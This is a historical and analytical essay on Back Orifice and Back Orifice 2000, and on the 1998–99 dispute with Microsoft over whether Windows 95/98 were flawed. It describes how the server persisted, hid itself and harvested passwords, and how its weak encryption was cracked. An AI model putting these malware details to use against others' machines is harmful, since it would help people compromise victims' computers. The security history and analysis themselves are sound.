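# Back Orifice and Microsoft's claim that remote-control trojans were not a Windows flaw

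## What was Back Orifice, and what did it do to a Windows computer?

Back Orifice is a program that lets one person operate another person's Windows computer over a network. Sir Dystic, a member of the American hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow, wrote it, and the group released it for free in August 1998. It worked on Windows 95 and Windows 98, Microsoft's operating systems for home and ordinary office use. The name is a pun on BackOffice, an otherwise unrelated suite of Microsoft server software. One day after the release, Microsoft replied in *Information on the "Back Orifice" Program* (1998) that the program exposed no security flaw in Windows, because a user had to choose to install it. The strength of that reply depends on what the program did once it was running and what Windows allowed any running program to do.

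### The group and the release

The Cult of the Dead Cow (cDc) says it started in Lubbock, Texas, and has been active since 1984. Its members publish an electronic magazine, which they call the longest-running on the internet, and write their press releases largely as jokes. One release lists "numerous dance competitions" among the group's achievements, so the group's claim to be the most influential hackers in the world probably deserves little weight. Its technical documentation is more credible, since outside analysts took Back Orifice apart within days and confirmed much of what the group had written about it.

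The Cult of the Dead Cow gave two reasons for writing Back Orifice: to provide a tool for administrators and to draw attention to Microsoft's weak security. In the press release that announced the program on 21 July 1998, *Running a Microsoft Operating System on a Network?*, Sir Dystic named two "legitimate purposes" for it, helping users remotely and monitoring employees on a company network. The headline offered condolences to anyone who ran a Microsoft system on a network. Matt Richtel's New York Times article of 4 August, listed in a University of Fribourg online archive, said the aim was to get Microsoft to pay closer attention to security. Two members later told the television programme Frontline, in *reid and count zero*, that they had wanted to show how weak the security of Microsoft's products was. The two reasons are compatible, because a working tool for administrators makes a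 better demonstration than a toy would.

Accounts of the affair often confuse the dates. The Cult of the Dead Cow announced the program on 21 July and showed it on 1 August at DEF CON 6, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. InfoconDB's *Introducing Back Orfice for NT* (1998), a convention database entry, lists a fifty-minute talk starting at 4 p.m. (The title misspells the program's name and wrongly implies that the 1998 version ran on Windows NT.) Downloads began on 3 August. Microsoft's bulletin gives 21 July as the release date, an error that the Cult of the Dead Cow (1998) corrected in its reply.

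### What Windows 95 and 98 let a program do

On an operating system with user accounts, each program runs on behalf of a user, and the system checks that user's rights before it opens a file or changes a setting for the program. Unix had long worked this way. Only the administrator's account, "root", can alter the system's own files. If an ordinary user starts a hostile program, it gets only that user's rights, and an attacker who wants the whole machine must still find a way to become root. Windows NT, the separate line of Windows that Microsoft sold to businesses, also had accounts with different levels of privilege, and permissions on individual files.

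Windows 95 and 98 had only one level of privilege. A year after Back Orifice was released, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, "Any program that runs in Microsoft Windows 95 and 98 can do anything" (Schneier, 1999). There was no administrator's account for an attacker to capture, because every program already had an administrator's powers. Schneier thought this design might have made some sense for isolated desktop machines, where anyone able to run a program was already at the computer, but that it was absurd on the internet.

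Schneier was a harsh critic of Microsoft, but the company's own handbook for network administrators describes much the same facts. According to Microsoft's *Windows 95 Security*, Windows 95 used "network-based security instead of workstation security". Passwords and access rights controlled what people at other computers could reach through shared folders and printers, but did little to control what happened on the machine itself. Anyone who started the computer from a floppy disk could read the hard disk. An administrator could set rights for a shared directory but not for a single file. A user could get past the logon screen by clicking Cancel, unless an administrator had set a policy requiring a network server to approve each logon. Microsoft recommended Windows NT to customers who needed to protect files according to who was using the computer.

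One of the main jobs of the Windows 95 logon screen was to unlock a file where Windows stored the user's other passwords, so that people did not have to retype them for every server and shared folder. Someone new to Windows 95 could easily mistake the screen for an account system. Microsoft turned password storage on by default, and the file became one of the more useful things for an intruder to find.

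Windows NT could confine a program to a user's rights, but Schneier said that an administrator had to make more than 300 checks and changes to secure an NT machine, and that Microsoft assumed most people had administrator rights on their own desktop machines. So a typical NT desktop may have confined a hostile program much less than the design allowed.

### From first run to full control

Back Orifice had two parts, a server and a client. The server ran on the controlled computer, where it waited for requests and answered them. The person controlling that computer used the client, either by typing commands or through a window with menus. The server was about 120 kilobytes, which took well under a minute to download over a modem of the time.

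Someone or something had to run the server file once, after which it installed itself. It copied itself into the Windows system directory under the name " .exe" (a space, then the ending), unless the person distributing it had picked another name. It added an entry to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, so that it would start whenever the computer booted. Then it deleted the original file. While running, the server waited for messages on port 31337 (a port is a numbered channel that lets a computer sort incoming traffic). The number is also a joke, since it reads as "eleet", or elite, in hackers' spelling, where digits stand for letters. The group's manual, Cult of the Dead Cow's *Back Orifice Remote Administration System* (1998), describes these steps. ISS X-Force's *Cult of the Dead Cow Back Orifice Backdoor* (1998) records that the security company Internet Security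 Systems (ISS) found the same copied file, registry entry and port when it examined the program.

The person at the keyboard would have noticed very little. *Windows Security Concerns Rekindled* (1998), in the trade publication ESJ, reported that Back Orifice did not appear in the list of running programs that Windows 95 and 98 displayed when a user pressed Ctrl-Alt-Delete. A more thorough process viewer would have shown the server, but according to the Cult of the Dead Cow, Windows 95 did not come with one, and Windows 98 included one but did not install it by default. The program was not hard to find for someone who knew where to look. ISS told administrators to check the registry entry for unfamiliar names and to be suspicious of any file there of about 124,928 bytes.

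Most home users got a new network address each time they dialled in to an internet provider, so the client also needed a way to find the server. It could sweep a range of addresses by sending a short message to each one, and any Back Orifice server in that range replied with the name of its machine.

Once connected, the remote person had several dozen commands. They could list, copy, view and delete files, search the disk for a file by name, start or stop programs, and edit the registry. One command recorded keystrokes to a text file along with the name of the window in which the user typed them, which showed what a password was for. Others saved an image of the screen, or took video from a camera if the machine had one. The remote person could also display a message box with any text in it, freeze the computer or restart it. They could relay traffic through the computer to a third machine,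 where the connection would appear to come from the relay. Plug-ins, extra modules that ran inside the hidden server, added other functions. The Cult of the Dead Cow's plug-in page, *Back Orifice Unified Tool Transport plugins*, said the group had no part in making them, although the first one listed, a tool for recording network traffic, came from a member named DilDog.

The command for cached passwords best shows how Back Orifice relied on the design of Windows. It displayed the passwords that Windows had stored for the current user, including those for dial-up internet accounts and network drives. The group complained that Windows kept frequently used passwords in clear text. Microsoft's handbook describes the password file as encrypted, and adds that logging on unlocks it. Encryption might have protected a copy of the file taken away on a disk, but it made little difference to a victim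 of Back Orifice, which ran inside a session the user had already unlocked and obtained the passwords through documented Windows functions that any other program could use.

On its download page, *Back Orifice Windows Remote Administration Tool*, the Cult of the Dead Cow promised more control of the machine than the person at its keyboard had. In its reply to Microsoft, the group accepted that the program could do only what that person could do with suitable software. The reply was accurate about privileges. Back Orifice gained no rights that the user lacked, and it did not need to, because Windows 95 and 98 had no rights above the user's. The download page's claim was advertising, but it was partly true, because few users had software at hand that would log keystrokes or list stored passwords.

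Remote control was not new. Companies already bought remote administration tools, which let someone operate a computer from another one. Schneier named two respectable examples, pcAnywhere and Microsoft's own Systems Management Server. The antivirus company Sophos made the same comparison in *Back Orifice*, but still classed the program as undesirable because of how its makers had built it. Concealment alone does not cleanly separate Back Orifice from the commercial tools. Schneier noted that they had stealth modes too, although Back Orifice was better at hiding.

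It also had bugs. The keystroke recorder did not work in MS-DOS windows. If the remote user opened a DOS command prompt and the connection dropped at the wrong moment, two processes stayed in memory and nothing could stop them. The computer would then hang on its "Please wait" screen at shutdown, which might have made an attentive victim suspicious.

### A lock with 65,536 keys

The press release advertised encrypted communication, "so only the intended client can control the server". The encryption was very weak and is simple enough to work through.

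The person who set up a server could choose a password. Back Orifice did not use the password itself as the key. It first put the password through a hash, a calculation that turns text of any length into a value of fixed length, and here the value was two bytes long. Two bytes are 16 bits, so the number of possible keys is

2^16 = 65,536,

and it stays at 65,536 whether the password has four characters or forty.

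An eavesdropper could also tell when a guessed key was right, because every client request began with the same eight characters, `*!*QWTY?`, before it was encrypted. Analysts at ISS could capture a single request, decrypt it with each key in turn, and stop when those characters appeared. A wrong key would almost never produce all eight by chance.

That gave them the key, but they still needed a password to enter in the client. Any password with the same hash would work, so they generated random passwords and hashed them until one matched. If the hash spreads its results evenly, each attempt has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success, and the search takes about 65,000 attempts on average. ISS reported that the entire process took a few seconds at most on a Pentium-133, by then a fairly modest PC. DES, the standard commercial cipher of the period, used 56-bit keys and so had 2^40 times as many possible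 keys. If the Pentium needed one second to try every Back Orifice key, it would have needed about 35,000 years to try every DES key.

ISS analysts exploited the weakness by capturing a request and working out a usable password. They then had the server display a warning to the machine's administrator and shut itself down. A malicious eavesdropper could have used the same method to take over a machine that someone else had already compromised. Often even this would have been unnecessary, because an unconfigured server used no password and a configured one stored its password in readable text at the end of the program file.

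### Trojan, exploit or payload?

People at the time used several terms for Back Orifice, and much of the later argument depends on the differences between them. A Trojan horse, or trojan, is a program that does something harmful that the person running it did not expect. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a specific flaw to do something the system should have prevented. A payload is what an attacker runs after an exploit or a trick has given them access.

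By these definitions Back Orifice was a payload. Before the release, Omega (1998), speaking for the group in *cDc Responds to Questions About Back Orifice*, quoted with approval a Slashdot reader who wrote, "The program itself isn't an exploit." In its later reply to Microsoft, the group said more specifically that Back Orifice took advantage of no bugs and called no undocumented functions. This statement went against the group's interest, or at least its image, and the ISS analysis is consistent with it. ISS called the program a backdoor, which it defined as software that gives its installer later access without normal authorization and without "vulnerability exploitation".

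Omega also contrasted Back Orifice with a real exploit. DilDog had found a flaw in NetMeeting, Microsoft's program for online calls. An attacker could e-mail a victim a NetMeeting contact file that would cause a buffer overflow when opened. The program would write more data into a section of memory than would fit, and the excess, crafted by the attacker, would run as code. That code could then install Back Orifice or anything else. Here the malformed file is the exploit and Back Orifice is the payload. If Microsoft had fixed NetMeeting, the file would have stopped working, but Back Orifice would have kept running on every machine where someone had started it another way.

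It is less clear whether Back Orifice was a trojan. Omega rejected the word as inaccurate, arguing that trojans usually have a fixed and destructive purpose. That is a weak reason, since a program can deceive the person who runs it without destroying anything. UC Davis' *Back Orifice*, a catalogue entry from a university security laboratory, classifies the program as a Trojan horse attack, and a 1998 advisory hosted by Packet Storm uses the same label because users had to install the program or fall for a trick. But whether a program is a trojan depends on what someone expects it to do, so the same file can be a trojan in one case and not in another. A technician who knowingly put the server on an office computer to look after it was not running a trojan, but someone who ran BoSniffer was. ISS X-Force's *Windows Backdoors Update* (1998) warned of BoSniffer, which was Back Orifice distributed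 as a tool for detecting and removing Back Orifice.

Back Orifice was not an exploit, because it did not break any rule that Windows was designed to enforce. But a critic could still object that Windows enforced so few rules, so this does not settle whether Windows had a flaw.

### Back Orifice 2000

The Cult of the Dead Cow released a successor, Back Orifice 2000 (BO2K), on 10 July 1999 at the next DEF CON. DilDog wrote it, with input from Sir Dystic. The most important change was that it ran on Windows NT as well as on Windows 95 and 98. In 1998 Microsoft had told business customers that the original program could not affect NT. Two days before BO2K's release, Microsoft (1999) described a tool that could potentially monitor and control NT machines without the user's knowledge.

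The group also published the source code under the GNU General Public License, which allows anyone to modify and redistribute a program. Administrators could now inspect what they were installing, but antivirus companies had a harder job because their products recognised known files and anyone could compile a version that looked different. For this reason, pheras (1999), in *Back Orifice 2000 distributed with sources, under GPL*, expected variants to spread quickly, and Schneier doubted that anyone would ever discover all of them.

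The third change was "strong cryptography", in the words of the press release, but iss4cf0ng (2026), in *[Studying] Analyzing Back Orifice*, a hobbyist's dissection of the program, found that only the American edition offered Triple DES, a serious cipher at the time. This was probably because the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. Other copies used XOR, which combines each byte of the message with a byte of the key and is reversed by applying the same key again. The analyst sent one message made up of the letter A and another made up of the letter B, recorded both on the network, and combined the recorded bytes with the known letters. Both messages gave the same four bytes, 2b 34 6c 46, which were the key. Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion keys, far more than the 65,536 of the original program, but someone who knows part of a message does not have to search through them.

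## What did Microsoft claim, and how did the hackers answer?

Microsoft and the Cult of the Dead Cow agreed that Back Orifice exploited no bug in Windows. Microsoft concluded that the program revealed nothing wrong with Windows and, at first, that customers needed no special protection against it. But the group concluded that Windows 95 and 98 were insecure by design, because a program could take over the whole machine without exploiting a bug.

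### Before the bulletin

Microsoft staff dismissed the program before the public could download it. On 29 July 1998, Omega quoted a message that Paul Leach had sent to NTBugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws in Windows NT. Leach asked whether he would be "toast" if he installed this "Trojan cum virus" on Windows 95 or 98, and added, "What a revelation." Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, a history of hackers who became security professionals, identifies Leach as Microsoft's director of NT architecture. The group tended to blame the marketing department for Microsoft's statements, but this one came from a senior technical employee.

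Leach was partly right, since anyone who runs a hostile program should expect trouble. Omega answered that someone other than the victim could install Back Orifice, and turned the joke around by saying that someone who installed a Microsoft application could be toast too, given the flaw DilDog had found in NetMeeting. In Wired that same month, Karan Khanna, also speaking for Microsoft, called Back Orifice an administrator's tool, which was almost the same wording the group used.

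Microsoft had answered an earlier tool in much the same way. In March 1997 a free-software developer, Jeremy Allison, released pwdump, which let anyone with administrator rights on an NT machine copy its list of hashed passwords. Goerzen and Coleman quote Microsoft's reply that this was "not a security flaw in WindowsNT" and showed only how important it was to protect administrator accounts. They write that most of the security community disagreed. The reply was stronger for pwdump than it would be for Back Orifice, because an NT owner could keep administrator rights away from other people and programs, but on Windows 95 every program already had them.

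### How the bulletin changed in eight days

Microsoft published its bulletin on Back Orifice, MS98-010, on 4 August 1998 and revised it on 7 and 12 August. The early wording survives because the Cult of the Dead Cow copied it into a rebuttal, with the group's answers set beside Microsoft's sentences. The final version, which Microsoft (1998) kept online, differs from the early one on several points that the group had attacked.

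| Subject | Text of 4 August | Text of 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on security | Back Orifice does not "compromise the security of a Windows network" | It could introduce vulnerabilities on a computer where a user installs it |
| Powers once running | It has only the user's rights and privileges | No such statement |
| Home users who dial in | Generally not vulnerable if their provider gives them changing addresses | No such statement |
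| Firewalls | An attack fails if a firewall stands in the way | An attack fails if a "properly configured" firewall stands in the way |
| Design of Windows 95 and 98 | Their features generally let people use their computers safely | Microsoft did not design them to resist "all forms and intensities of attacks" |
| Precautions | Nothing special needed against the program | Nothing special needed against "external 'attacks'" from the program |

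Microsoft did not explain these changes, so it is unclear whether the rebuttal prompted them. According to the bulletin's revision list, the changes of 7 August were minor, and those of 12 August added information about Windows 95 and 98. The admission about those systems' design therefore probably dates from 12 August.

That admission is the most important change. Microsoft now explained that it had built the two systems for consumers, balancing security against ease of use and freedom of choice, and it advised anyone who needed more security to consider Windows NT Server. This was odd advice for home users, since NT Server was designed to run company networks. Microsoft was describing limited security as a choice it had made, yet in the same bulletin it still denied that Back Orifice exposed or exploited "any security issue" in Windows. The two statements are consistent only if a deliberate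 trade-off cannot be a security issue, and Microsoft gave no argument for that.

### The case that Windows was not at fault

Eleven months later Jason Garms, the lead product manager for Windows NT security, put the company's case more fully in an interview that Microsoft (1999) published two days before the release of Back Orifice 2000. Asked whether a flaw in Windows let outsiders control PCs, Garms answered, "Absolutely not," and a little later, "The flaw is actually Back Orifice itself." Taken together with the bulletin, the interview gives Microsoft's strongest argument:

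1. Back Orifice does nothing until someone runs it on the computer.
2. Once running, it can do only what the user could do.
3. Respectable commercial programs for remote control can do much the same.
4. Programmers can write such a program for any kind of computer, and have done so.
5. So the harm comes from the program and from whoever planted it, and not from a flaw in Windows.

The four premises are true, or close to it. But limiting Back Orifice to the user's rights gave little protection on Windows 95 and 98, where those rights covered everything. In its rebuttal, the group pointed out that those rights included connecting to other machines under anyone's name and password, and running other programs that could contain their own exploits. Microsoft's sentence about the user's rights sounds as if it describes a restriction, and readers who knew Unix or NT would probably have taken it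 as one.

The point about other kinds of computer is also true, but it omits a difference between Unix and Windows 95 and 98. Omega had accepted a comparison with a "root-kit", a set of tools that an intruder uses to keep control of a Unix machine, so the group did not think such software could exist only on Windows. But an intruder on Unix had to obtain the administrator's powers before taking over the whole machine. In the same interview, Garms relied on a similar barrier in Windows NT. He suspected, but had not been able to check, that only an administrator could install Back Orifice 2000 on NT, and he counted this as protection for companies that ran NT with care. If separate privileges protected NT customers, Windows 95 and 98 customers were less protected without them.

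Microsoft's premises therefore show that Back Orifice was not an exploit and that someone other than Microsoft was responsible for each attack. They do not rule out that the design of Windows affected how much an attacker could do. Microsoft's conclusion also requires the premise that a vendor is responsible only for mistakes in its code, not for what it chose to leave out.

### The three conditions for an attack

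In the bulletin, Microsoft said that an attack required "a very specific chain of events": the user had to install the program or be tricked into installing it, the attacker had to know the computer's IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet), and the attacker had to be able to connect to the machine directly. The trade news service Tech Monitor accepted all three conditions and agreed that they reduced the danger, but the group disputed them all.

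The group replied that installing Back Orifice only required someone or something to run the file, and that exploits could do this without the user's approval or knowledge. They were right that this was possible, since DilDog's NetMeeting attack worked this way. Microsoft was also dealing with a weakness in e-mail programs. On 29 July Microsoft (1998) had warned that malicious hackers could target customers through the way Outlook 98 and Outlook Express handled file attachments. Microsoft (1998) last revised the bulletin on that problem on 11 August, one day before the final text on Back Orifice came out. None of this proves that anyone used the Outlook weakness to plant Back Orifice, but Microsoft's security staff had reason to know that a program could be installed without the user deciding to run it.

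Microsoft's claim that the user might be tricked was more defensible, and it covers many cases. In its press release of 21 July, the Cult of the Dead Cow advertised that a distributor could attach the server to any Windows program, which would then run normally after installing it. Someone could pass on a working game with Back Orifice inside, and the person who ran it would have chosen only to play a game. The bulletin's blunter statement that "a user must make the choice to install it" is wrong in this case. Tech Monitor pointed out that many victims would not know they were installing anything. John Vranesevich, the founder of the hacker site AntiOnline, advised people to install only what came from a trusted source, and left them to decide which sources to trust.

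Some people installed Back Orifice without being tricked. Another Tech Monitor report said that its correspondent, while researching the program, downloaded the server and accidentally installed it on a company PC. Removing it took "a couple of frantic emails". Sir Dystic told BBC Panorama that huge numbers of people had infected themselves after hearing about the program in the news, by downloading the package and running every file without reading the documentation. Strictly speaking, all of these people had ignored Microsoft's advice about unknown software. But following that advice was a lot to expect of beginners when a technology reporter writing about the program had failed to do so.

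The group was right, and Microsoft mostly wrong, about whether an attacker needed to know a computer's address beforehand, because the client could sweep a range of addresses. Microsoft also said early on that dial-up customers were protected by their changing addresses. The group answered that a provider usually drew these from the same block, which an attacker could search again. Changing addresses may have given some protection to someone an attacker was looking for specifically, but almost none against an attacker who would accept any victim.

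Microsoft and the group disagreed about direct connection partly because of wording. Microsoft at first wrote as if any firewall, a barrier that decides which network traffic may pass, would be enough. The group replied that Back Orifice could use any open port. If the firewall let through any UDP packets, which are short messages that need no established connection, the client and server could communicate. The server could also send files out over TCP, the more usual method for transferring them. Omega had already explained that firewalls tend to restrict outgoing traffic less than incoming traffic, while granting that Back Orifice was not designed to break through a firewall. The group itself recommended "a good, properly configured firewall" for protection, so little disagreement remained on this point once Microsoft added the words "properly configured".

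Microsoft was broadly right that a firewall could protect a company, although the group noted that one at the edge of the network does not stop a nosy colleague or an employer on the inside. The group also pointed to the hundreds of thousands of home Windows machines that dialled in through an internet provider, where it thought a firewall would block too much of the internet to be practical. An attacker could find most of these machines by searching for their addresses and then connect directly, so of the steps Microsoft said an attack required, only installing Back Orifice remained a real obstacle.

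### Documented functions and the argument from design

The group based its main argument on the fact that Microsoft relied on most. It wrote that Back Orifice did nothing that Windows 95 and 98 were "not intended to do". The program used only functions that Microsoft had built into Windows and documented for programmers, even to create shared folders that the user could not see. Microsoft could not remove these abilities by fixing a bug, because there was no bug. The group concluded that the design was the problem and that no amount of "safe computing" by users could make up for it.

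This argument is stronger than the claim that Back Orifice had found a security hole, but it is incomplete. Documented functions can have good uses. A technician who repairs computers remotely, for example, needs to read files, change settings and start programs. To show that the design was at fault, the group also needed to show that Microsoft could have offered these functions with more control over who used them.

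Near the end of their rebuttal, the hackers proposed that Windows let people monitor, and even prevent, a program's access to the disk and the registry. They said people could then run unfamiliar software with confidence, and a malicious author, a virus or an ordinary malfunction could do no damage. The last claim is too optimistic, since a program with no access to files can still deceive the person using it. But the proposal would have dealt with much of what Back Orifice did, and it was the most specific suggestion in the exchange for making Windows safer.

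Reid, a member of the group, conceded to Frontline that Microsoft needed new versions of Windows to work with older, insecure ones, and that this might be a legitimate technical obstacle to fixing the weakness. He added that if the world's largest software company could not overcome it, everyone was in trouble. His concession weakens the charge that Microsoft did not care, but the argument about design still stands, because there can only be an obstacle to fixing a weakness if the weakness exists.

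Microsoft told customers never to run software from unknown sources and to prefer programs with a digital signature, a code that identifies the publisher and shows that nobody has altered the file. The group answered that people used to write PC software for fun and share it with friends, and that this rule would leave only large companies. A signature also doesn't show that a program is harmless, although Microsoft wrote that signatures verified both "authenticity and safety".

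Only one report describes a Microsoft employee accepting the argument from design. On 4 August Scott Culp, the security product manager for Windows NT Server, e-mailed the group to ask about "the security vulnerabilities you believe it exploits". The group says it telephoned him at once and told him the biggest one was Windows 95 and 98, "to which he agreed". The e-mail appears in the rebuttal, but only the group described the call, and Culp's agreement would be weak evidence of what Microsoft believed if he was only being polite. The group also complained about Microsoft's announcement later that day that it had tried to reach them and received no reply.

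### What "no flaw" was supposed to prove

Microsoft said that Back Orifice exploited no bug, that the program revealed no security weakness in Windows, and that customers needed no special precautions. Much of the confusion came from Microsoft treating these as a single claim, though each needs its own evidence.

Microsoft's claim about bugs was correct, and the group said so itself. The next claim needs more support, even under the narrowest definition of a security weakness, because a system can be weak without containing a mistake. In the final bulletin, Microsoft gave evidence against that claim by acknowledging that it had balanced security against other aims.

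The claim about precautions does not follow from either of the others. People need to guard against a dangerous program whether or not it uses a bug, and one that uses none may call for more care, since no fix to Windows would stop it. Microsoft reasoned that Back Orifice could do nothing until it was installed, which is true of every trojan. In the same section of the bulletin, Microsoft told customers to refuse unknown software, companies to monitor their networks, and administrators to block unsigned programs at the firewall, and it called most of these precautions "normal". It also linked to the ISS advisory on how to search a machine for Back Orifice in particular, and such a search was surely a special precaution.

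Microsoft's reassurance to NT customers had a similar gap. It wrote that the program did not threaten them in any way because it did not run on NT. In ESJ's *Remote Administrative Command GUI Wreaks Havoc on Windows* (1998), David Bovee, a security engineer at the internet provider Verio Northwest, explained how it could still threaten NT indirectly. Many companies ran Windows 95 on desks and NT on servers, and the Windows 95 machines stored people's passwords for the NT network. An intruder could use one of Back Orifice's main features to collect those passwords, log on to the network as an ordinary user, and then run a separate attack such as GetAdmin to gain administrator rights. Bovee had seen Back Orifice reveal his screen-saver password, but he had not yet seen it decode the file of network passwords, although the group said that it displayed them.

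By July 1999 Microsoft had dropped its advice that no special precautions were necessary. Garms said customers should take any threat of this kind "very seriously", and that the company was working with antivirus firms so their products could find and remove the new version. He still claimed that Windows had no flaw.

Reid told Frontline that Microsoft first called the program unimportant, then malicious, and less than a week later a safe tool in professional hands. Microsoft's position did shift, but less erratically than Reid remembered, and the dated statements do not fit his order well. Khanna described the program as an administrator's tool in July, before its release, and the bulletin of 12 August warned people away from it.

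### A tool for administrators that installed itself in secret

The group was also inconsistent about what it had made. Its press release of 21 July was titled "SECURITY ALERT" but also listed the program's "legitimate purposes". Microsoft complained in its bulletin that it could not tell whether the group was offering an administrative tool or demonstrating a vulnerability. A program can do both, but several of Back Orifice's features are hard to explain as help for administrators.

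Employee monitoring is one possible explanation for the concealment. The press release named it as a purpose, and the group maintained that employers in most American states could lawfully use Back Orifice on staff. Hiding the server inside another program is harder to defend, since an administrator responsible for a computer can normally just install what is needed. The release also promised "everything you need to distribute and control any number of machines" and offered the package to anyone who wanted to download it. A network administrator might want that, but so would someone trying to control other people's computers.

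ITPro Today's *Back Orifice 2000* (1999), a column by a writer who had tried the second version, took the program's ability to hide itself as proof of the group's real motive. The writer found that BO2K could hide its process or give it a harmless name such as Internet Explorer, while the commercial program pcAnywhere left obvious traces all over the system. After a week's thought, the columnist admitted that the group was "somewhat correct" about NT, whose security needed improvement. The group's criticism of Windows could be true even if its motive for releasing the program was bad.

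The FBI took a harsher view of the program. The Outline's *Behind the scenes with the hacktivists who took on Microsoft* describes FBI files that members of the group obtained under freedom of information law. The internet provider Mindspring had told the FBI that intruders were using Back Orifice on its customers' machines. Agents noted that the group called it an administration tool, but wrote that the material released with it "clearly indicates that BO is a hacker tool". The FBI's Atlanta division found no evidence of a crime in its area and closed its investigation.

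The group changed some of this in the second version, BO2K. Its spokesman, Deth Veggie, told BBC Panorama that BO2K had no default port or password, so each person had to set it up and nobody could install it by accident. The group also made the hidden mode optional and off by default. These are sensible choices for an administrator's tool, and they make the first version look worse, because the group could have made them in 1998.

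### Microsoft's own hidden mode

Microsoft's case against BO2K relied heavily on the program's ability to hide. *PR from MS about BO2K* (Schulte, 1999), a post to the security mailing list Bugtraq, quotes part of the company's statement. Microsoft wrote that remote-control software was "not malicious in and of itself", but that BO2K was different because its authors intended it for malicious use and gave it stealth that had "no purpose other than to make it difficult to detect".

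Cult of the Dead Cow replied on 19 July 1999 with *Don't Worry Windows Users, Everything Will BO2K*, a release that mockingly challenged Microsoft to recall every copy of Systems Management Server, Microsoft's own remote administration product. It also urged antivirus companies to detect the product as they did BO2K. The release quoted a Microsoft document that said an administrator could set up remote control so that there was "never any visible or audible indication" of a session. In the document, Microsoft wrote that it had made the feature so flexible because customers' demands ranged from one extreme to the other. It told administrators to consider company policy and local law before watching anyone unannounced.

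This was the group's most effective reply because it used Microsoft's own words to refute a specific claim. Microsoft had said that stealth had no purpose except to avoid detection, but it was selling stealth to customers who had asked for it. The Register's *Microsoft, stealth bombing and the hacker challenge* (1999) sided with the group and added an example from 1995, when a Windows 95 registration program let Microsoft covertly check what software was on a customer's PC. The article shows that some of the press accepted the comparison, but it adds little evidence for it because The Register was plainly enjoying Microsoft's discomfort.

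The comparison did not fully show that the two programs were equivalent. Microsoft's document warned administrators about their legal duties to the people they watched, while the first Back Orifice could arrive inside a game from a stranger. Omega, comparing the two products in July 1998, had mentioned that Back Orifice was free and small. Those traits help an administrator with a small budget, but they also make a program easy to plant.

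The comparison also caused trouble for Microsoft's wider argument. To show that Windows was sound, Garms said that BO2K was "little different" in its powers from legitimate remote-control software. To show that BO2K was malicious, he said that it had no purpose except to harm people. He could hold both views only if the difference lay in something other than the program's powers, and concealment had turned out to be a poor candidate. Consent is a better one. A support technician operates a computer with the agreement of its owner, and an intruder does not. But then it matters whether an owner can find out what is running and refuse it, and Windows 95 gave people little help with either. (Garms was also judging a program that he had not seen, since Microsoft had been unable to get an early copy.)

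### Who was to blame?

In August 1999, Schneier divided the blame between the group, careless users and Microsoft. He was sure the release had not made the world safer, and cited Sir Dystic's own forecast that every 14-year-old who wanted to be a hacker would try the program. He held victims partly responsible because an attacker could do nothing until someone made a security mistake, although he admitted that such mistakes were easy to provoke. He also blamed Microsoft for never designing its operating systems to be secure, which was why the program could do so much damage.

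Schneier's account is more convincing than either side's, except that he went too far in saying that a sufficiently vigilant person could never fall victim. An exploit could install the server without any mistake by the user. Garms blamed the group and the program, while Deth Veggie told BBC Panorama that the "ultimate responsibility" lay with the people who had made a flawed product. More than one party can be to blame, and the group's bad behavior does not reduce Microsoft's share.

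Cult of the Dead Cow's first public defence of its ethics, *Morality Alert*, dated 6 August 1998, was poor. It asked whether the release had been immoral, then spent much of its answer accusing Microsoft of putting sales in China ahead of human rights. Even if fair, the accusation had no bearing on whether people should hand out remote-control software to strangers. The statement ended by comparing the group to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods, and leaving the verdict to history.

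Members of the Cult of the Dead Cow, the group that released Back Orifice, later made better arguments. Sir Dystic told BBC Panorama that similar programs had been circulating for six months to a year, and that antivirus companies began to look for them only after the publicity about Back Orifice. If so, the release protected some people from tools they had never heard of. Deth Veggie said the group had deliberately limited the program so that it could not copy itself to other machines or change its form to escape detection. Those limits probably prevented a good deal of harm. Sir Dystic also said that hundreds of people had emailed him, that some had lost control of their computers, and that none of them blamed him. This is weaker evidence, because people who write to a hacker about his program are not typical of its victims.

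Deth Veggie liked to compare Windows with the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car notorious for catching fire when hit from behind. He argued that Ford was responsible for the car, not Ralph Nader, the campaigner who had pointed out the danger. The comparison suits a talk about insecure software, but it fits the release less well because the group also gave everyone a convenient way to cause the harm it warned about. In *The Cowboys of Cyberspace*, a report from the convention where the group launched BO2K, Booth objected that hackers who publish such tools are handing "loaded guns" to anyone with a grudge. He also doubted that this would hurt Microsoft, which could profit by selling a newer version.

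Evidence for the loaded-gun objection includes ISS X-Force's report of a "dramatic increase" in backdoor compromises within six weeks of the first release. The journalist Joseph Menn, who wrote a book about the group, granted that the programs gave unskilled intruders a way into Windows machines. In CyberWire's *Cult of the Dead Cow author Joseph Menn extended interview*, he still defended the releases as completely justifiable, because criminals could already break in and Microsoft, in his view, was doing nothing about it. Schneier agreed that Microsoft responded only to demonstrations, writing that it denied threats described in academic papers but that a hacking tool got its attention. He was "not sure" that the world would have been safer without this one.

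Menn's defence holds only if the releases achieved something that a milder demonstration could not, and the participants had doubts about what they had achieved. Reid told Frontline that the group had wanted Microsoft to admit the problem or build a strong security model, and that neither had happened. In 2019 Deth Veggie told The Outline that it had probably been "idealistic" to expect a company of that size to fix its products instead of managing the publicity.

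The group could also have caused less harm and still held its demonstration in Las Vegas. By its own account, it announced the first program more than a month before releasing it, and it complained that Microsoft had shown no interest. But the announcement did not help anyone detect the program. Garms said that neither Microsoft nor the antivirus companies had been able to obtain a copy of BO2K before its release. If the group had given the antivirus companies a copy a week or two early, their customers would have had some protection on the day of the release.

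## Was there a flaw in Windows?

In its first bulletin on Back Orifice, Microsoft wrote that the program did not "compromise the security of a Windows network". The Cult of the Dead Cow asked in reply where Microsoft was getting its definition. The question was fair, because the bulletin did not give one. Microsoft later published definitions of a security vulnerability, as did the organisation behind CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list that gives each known vulnerability a unique number.

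Back Orifice itself is not a flaw in Windows under any of these definitions, because it was a separate program that Microsoft did not write. The dispute is about the design of Windows 95 and 98, which gave every program full control of the computer. The definitions differ on whether that design was a flaw, usually because of a single condition.

| Definition | Condition that decides the case | Was the design a vulnerability? |
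|---|---|---|
| Culp's early definition for Microsoft | Prevention must be infeasible even with proper use | Arguable |
| Microsoft's later definition | The weakness must be inadvertent | No |
| CVE in 1999 | Some reasonable security policy must treat it as a problem | Not a "universal vulnerability", but probably an "exposure" |
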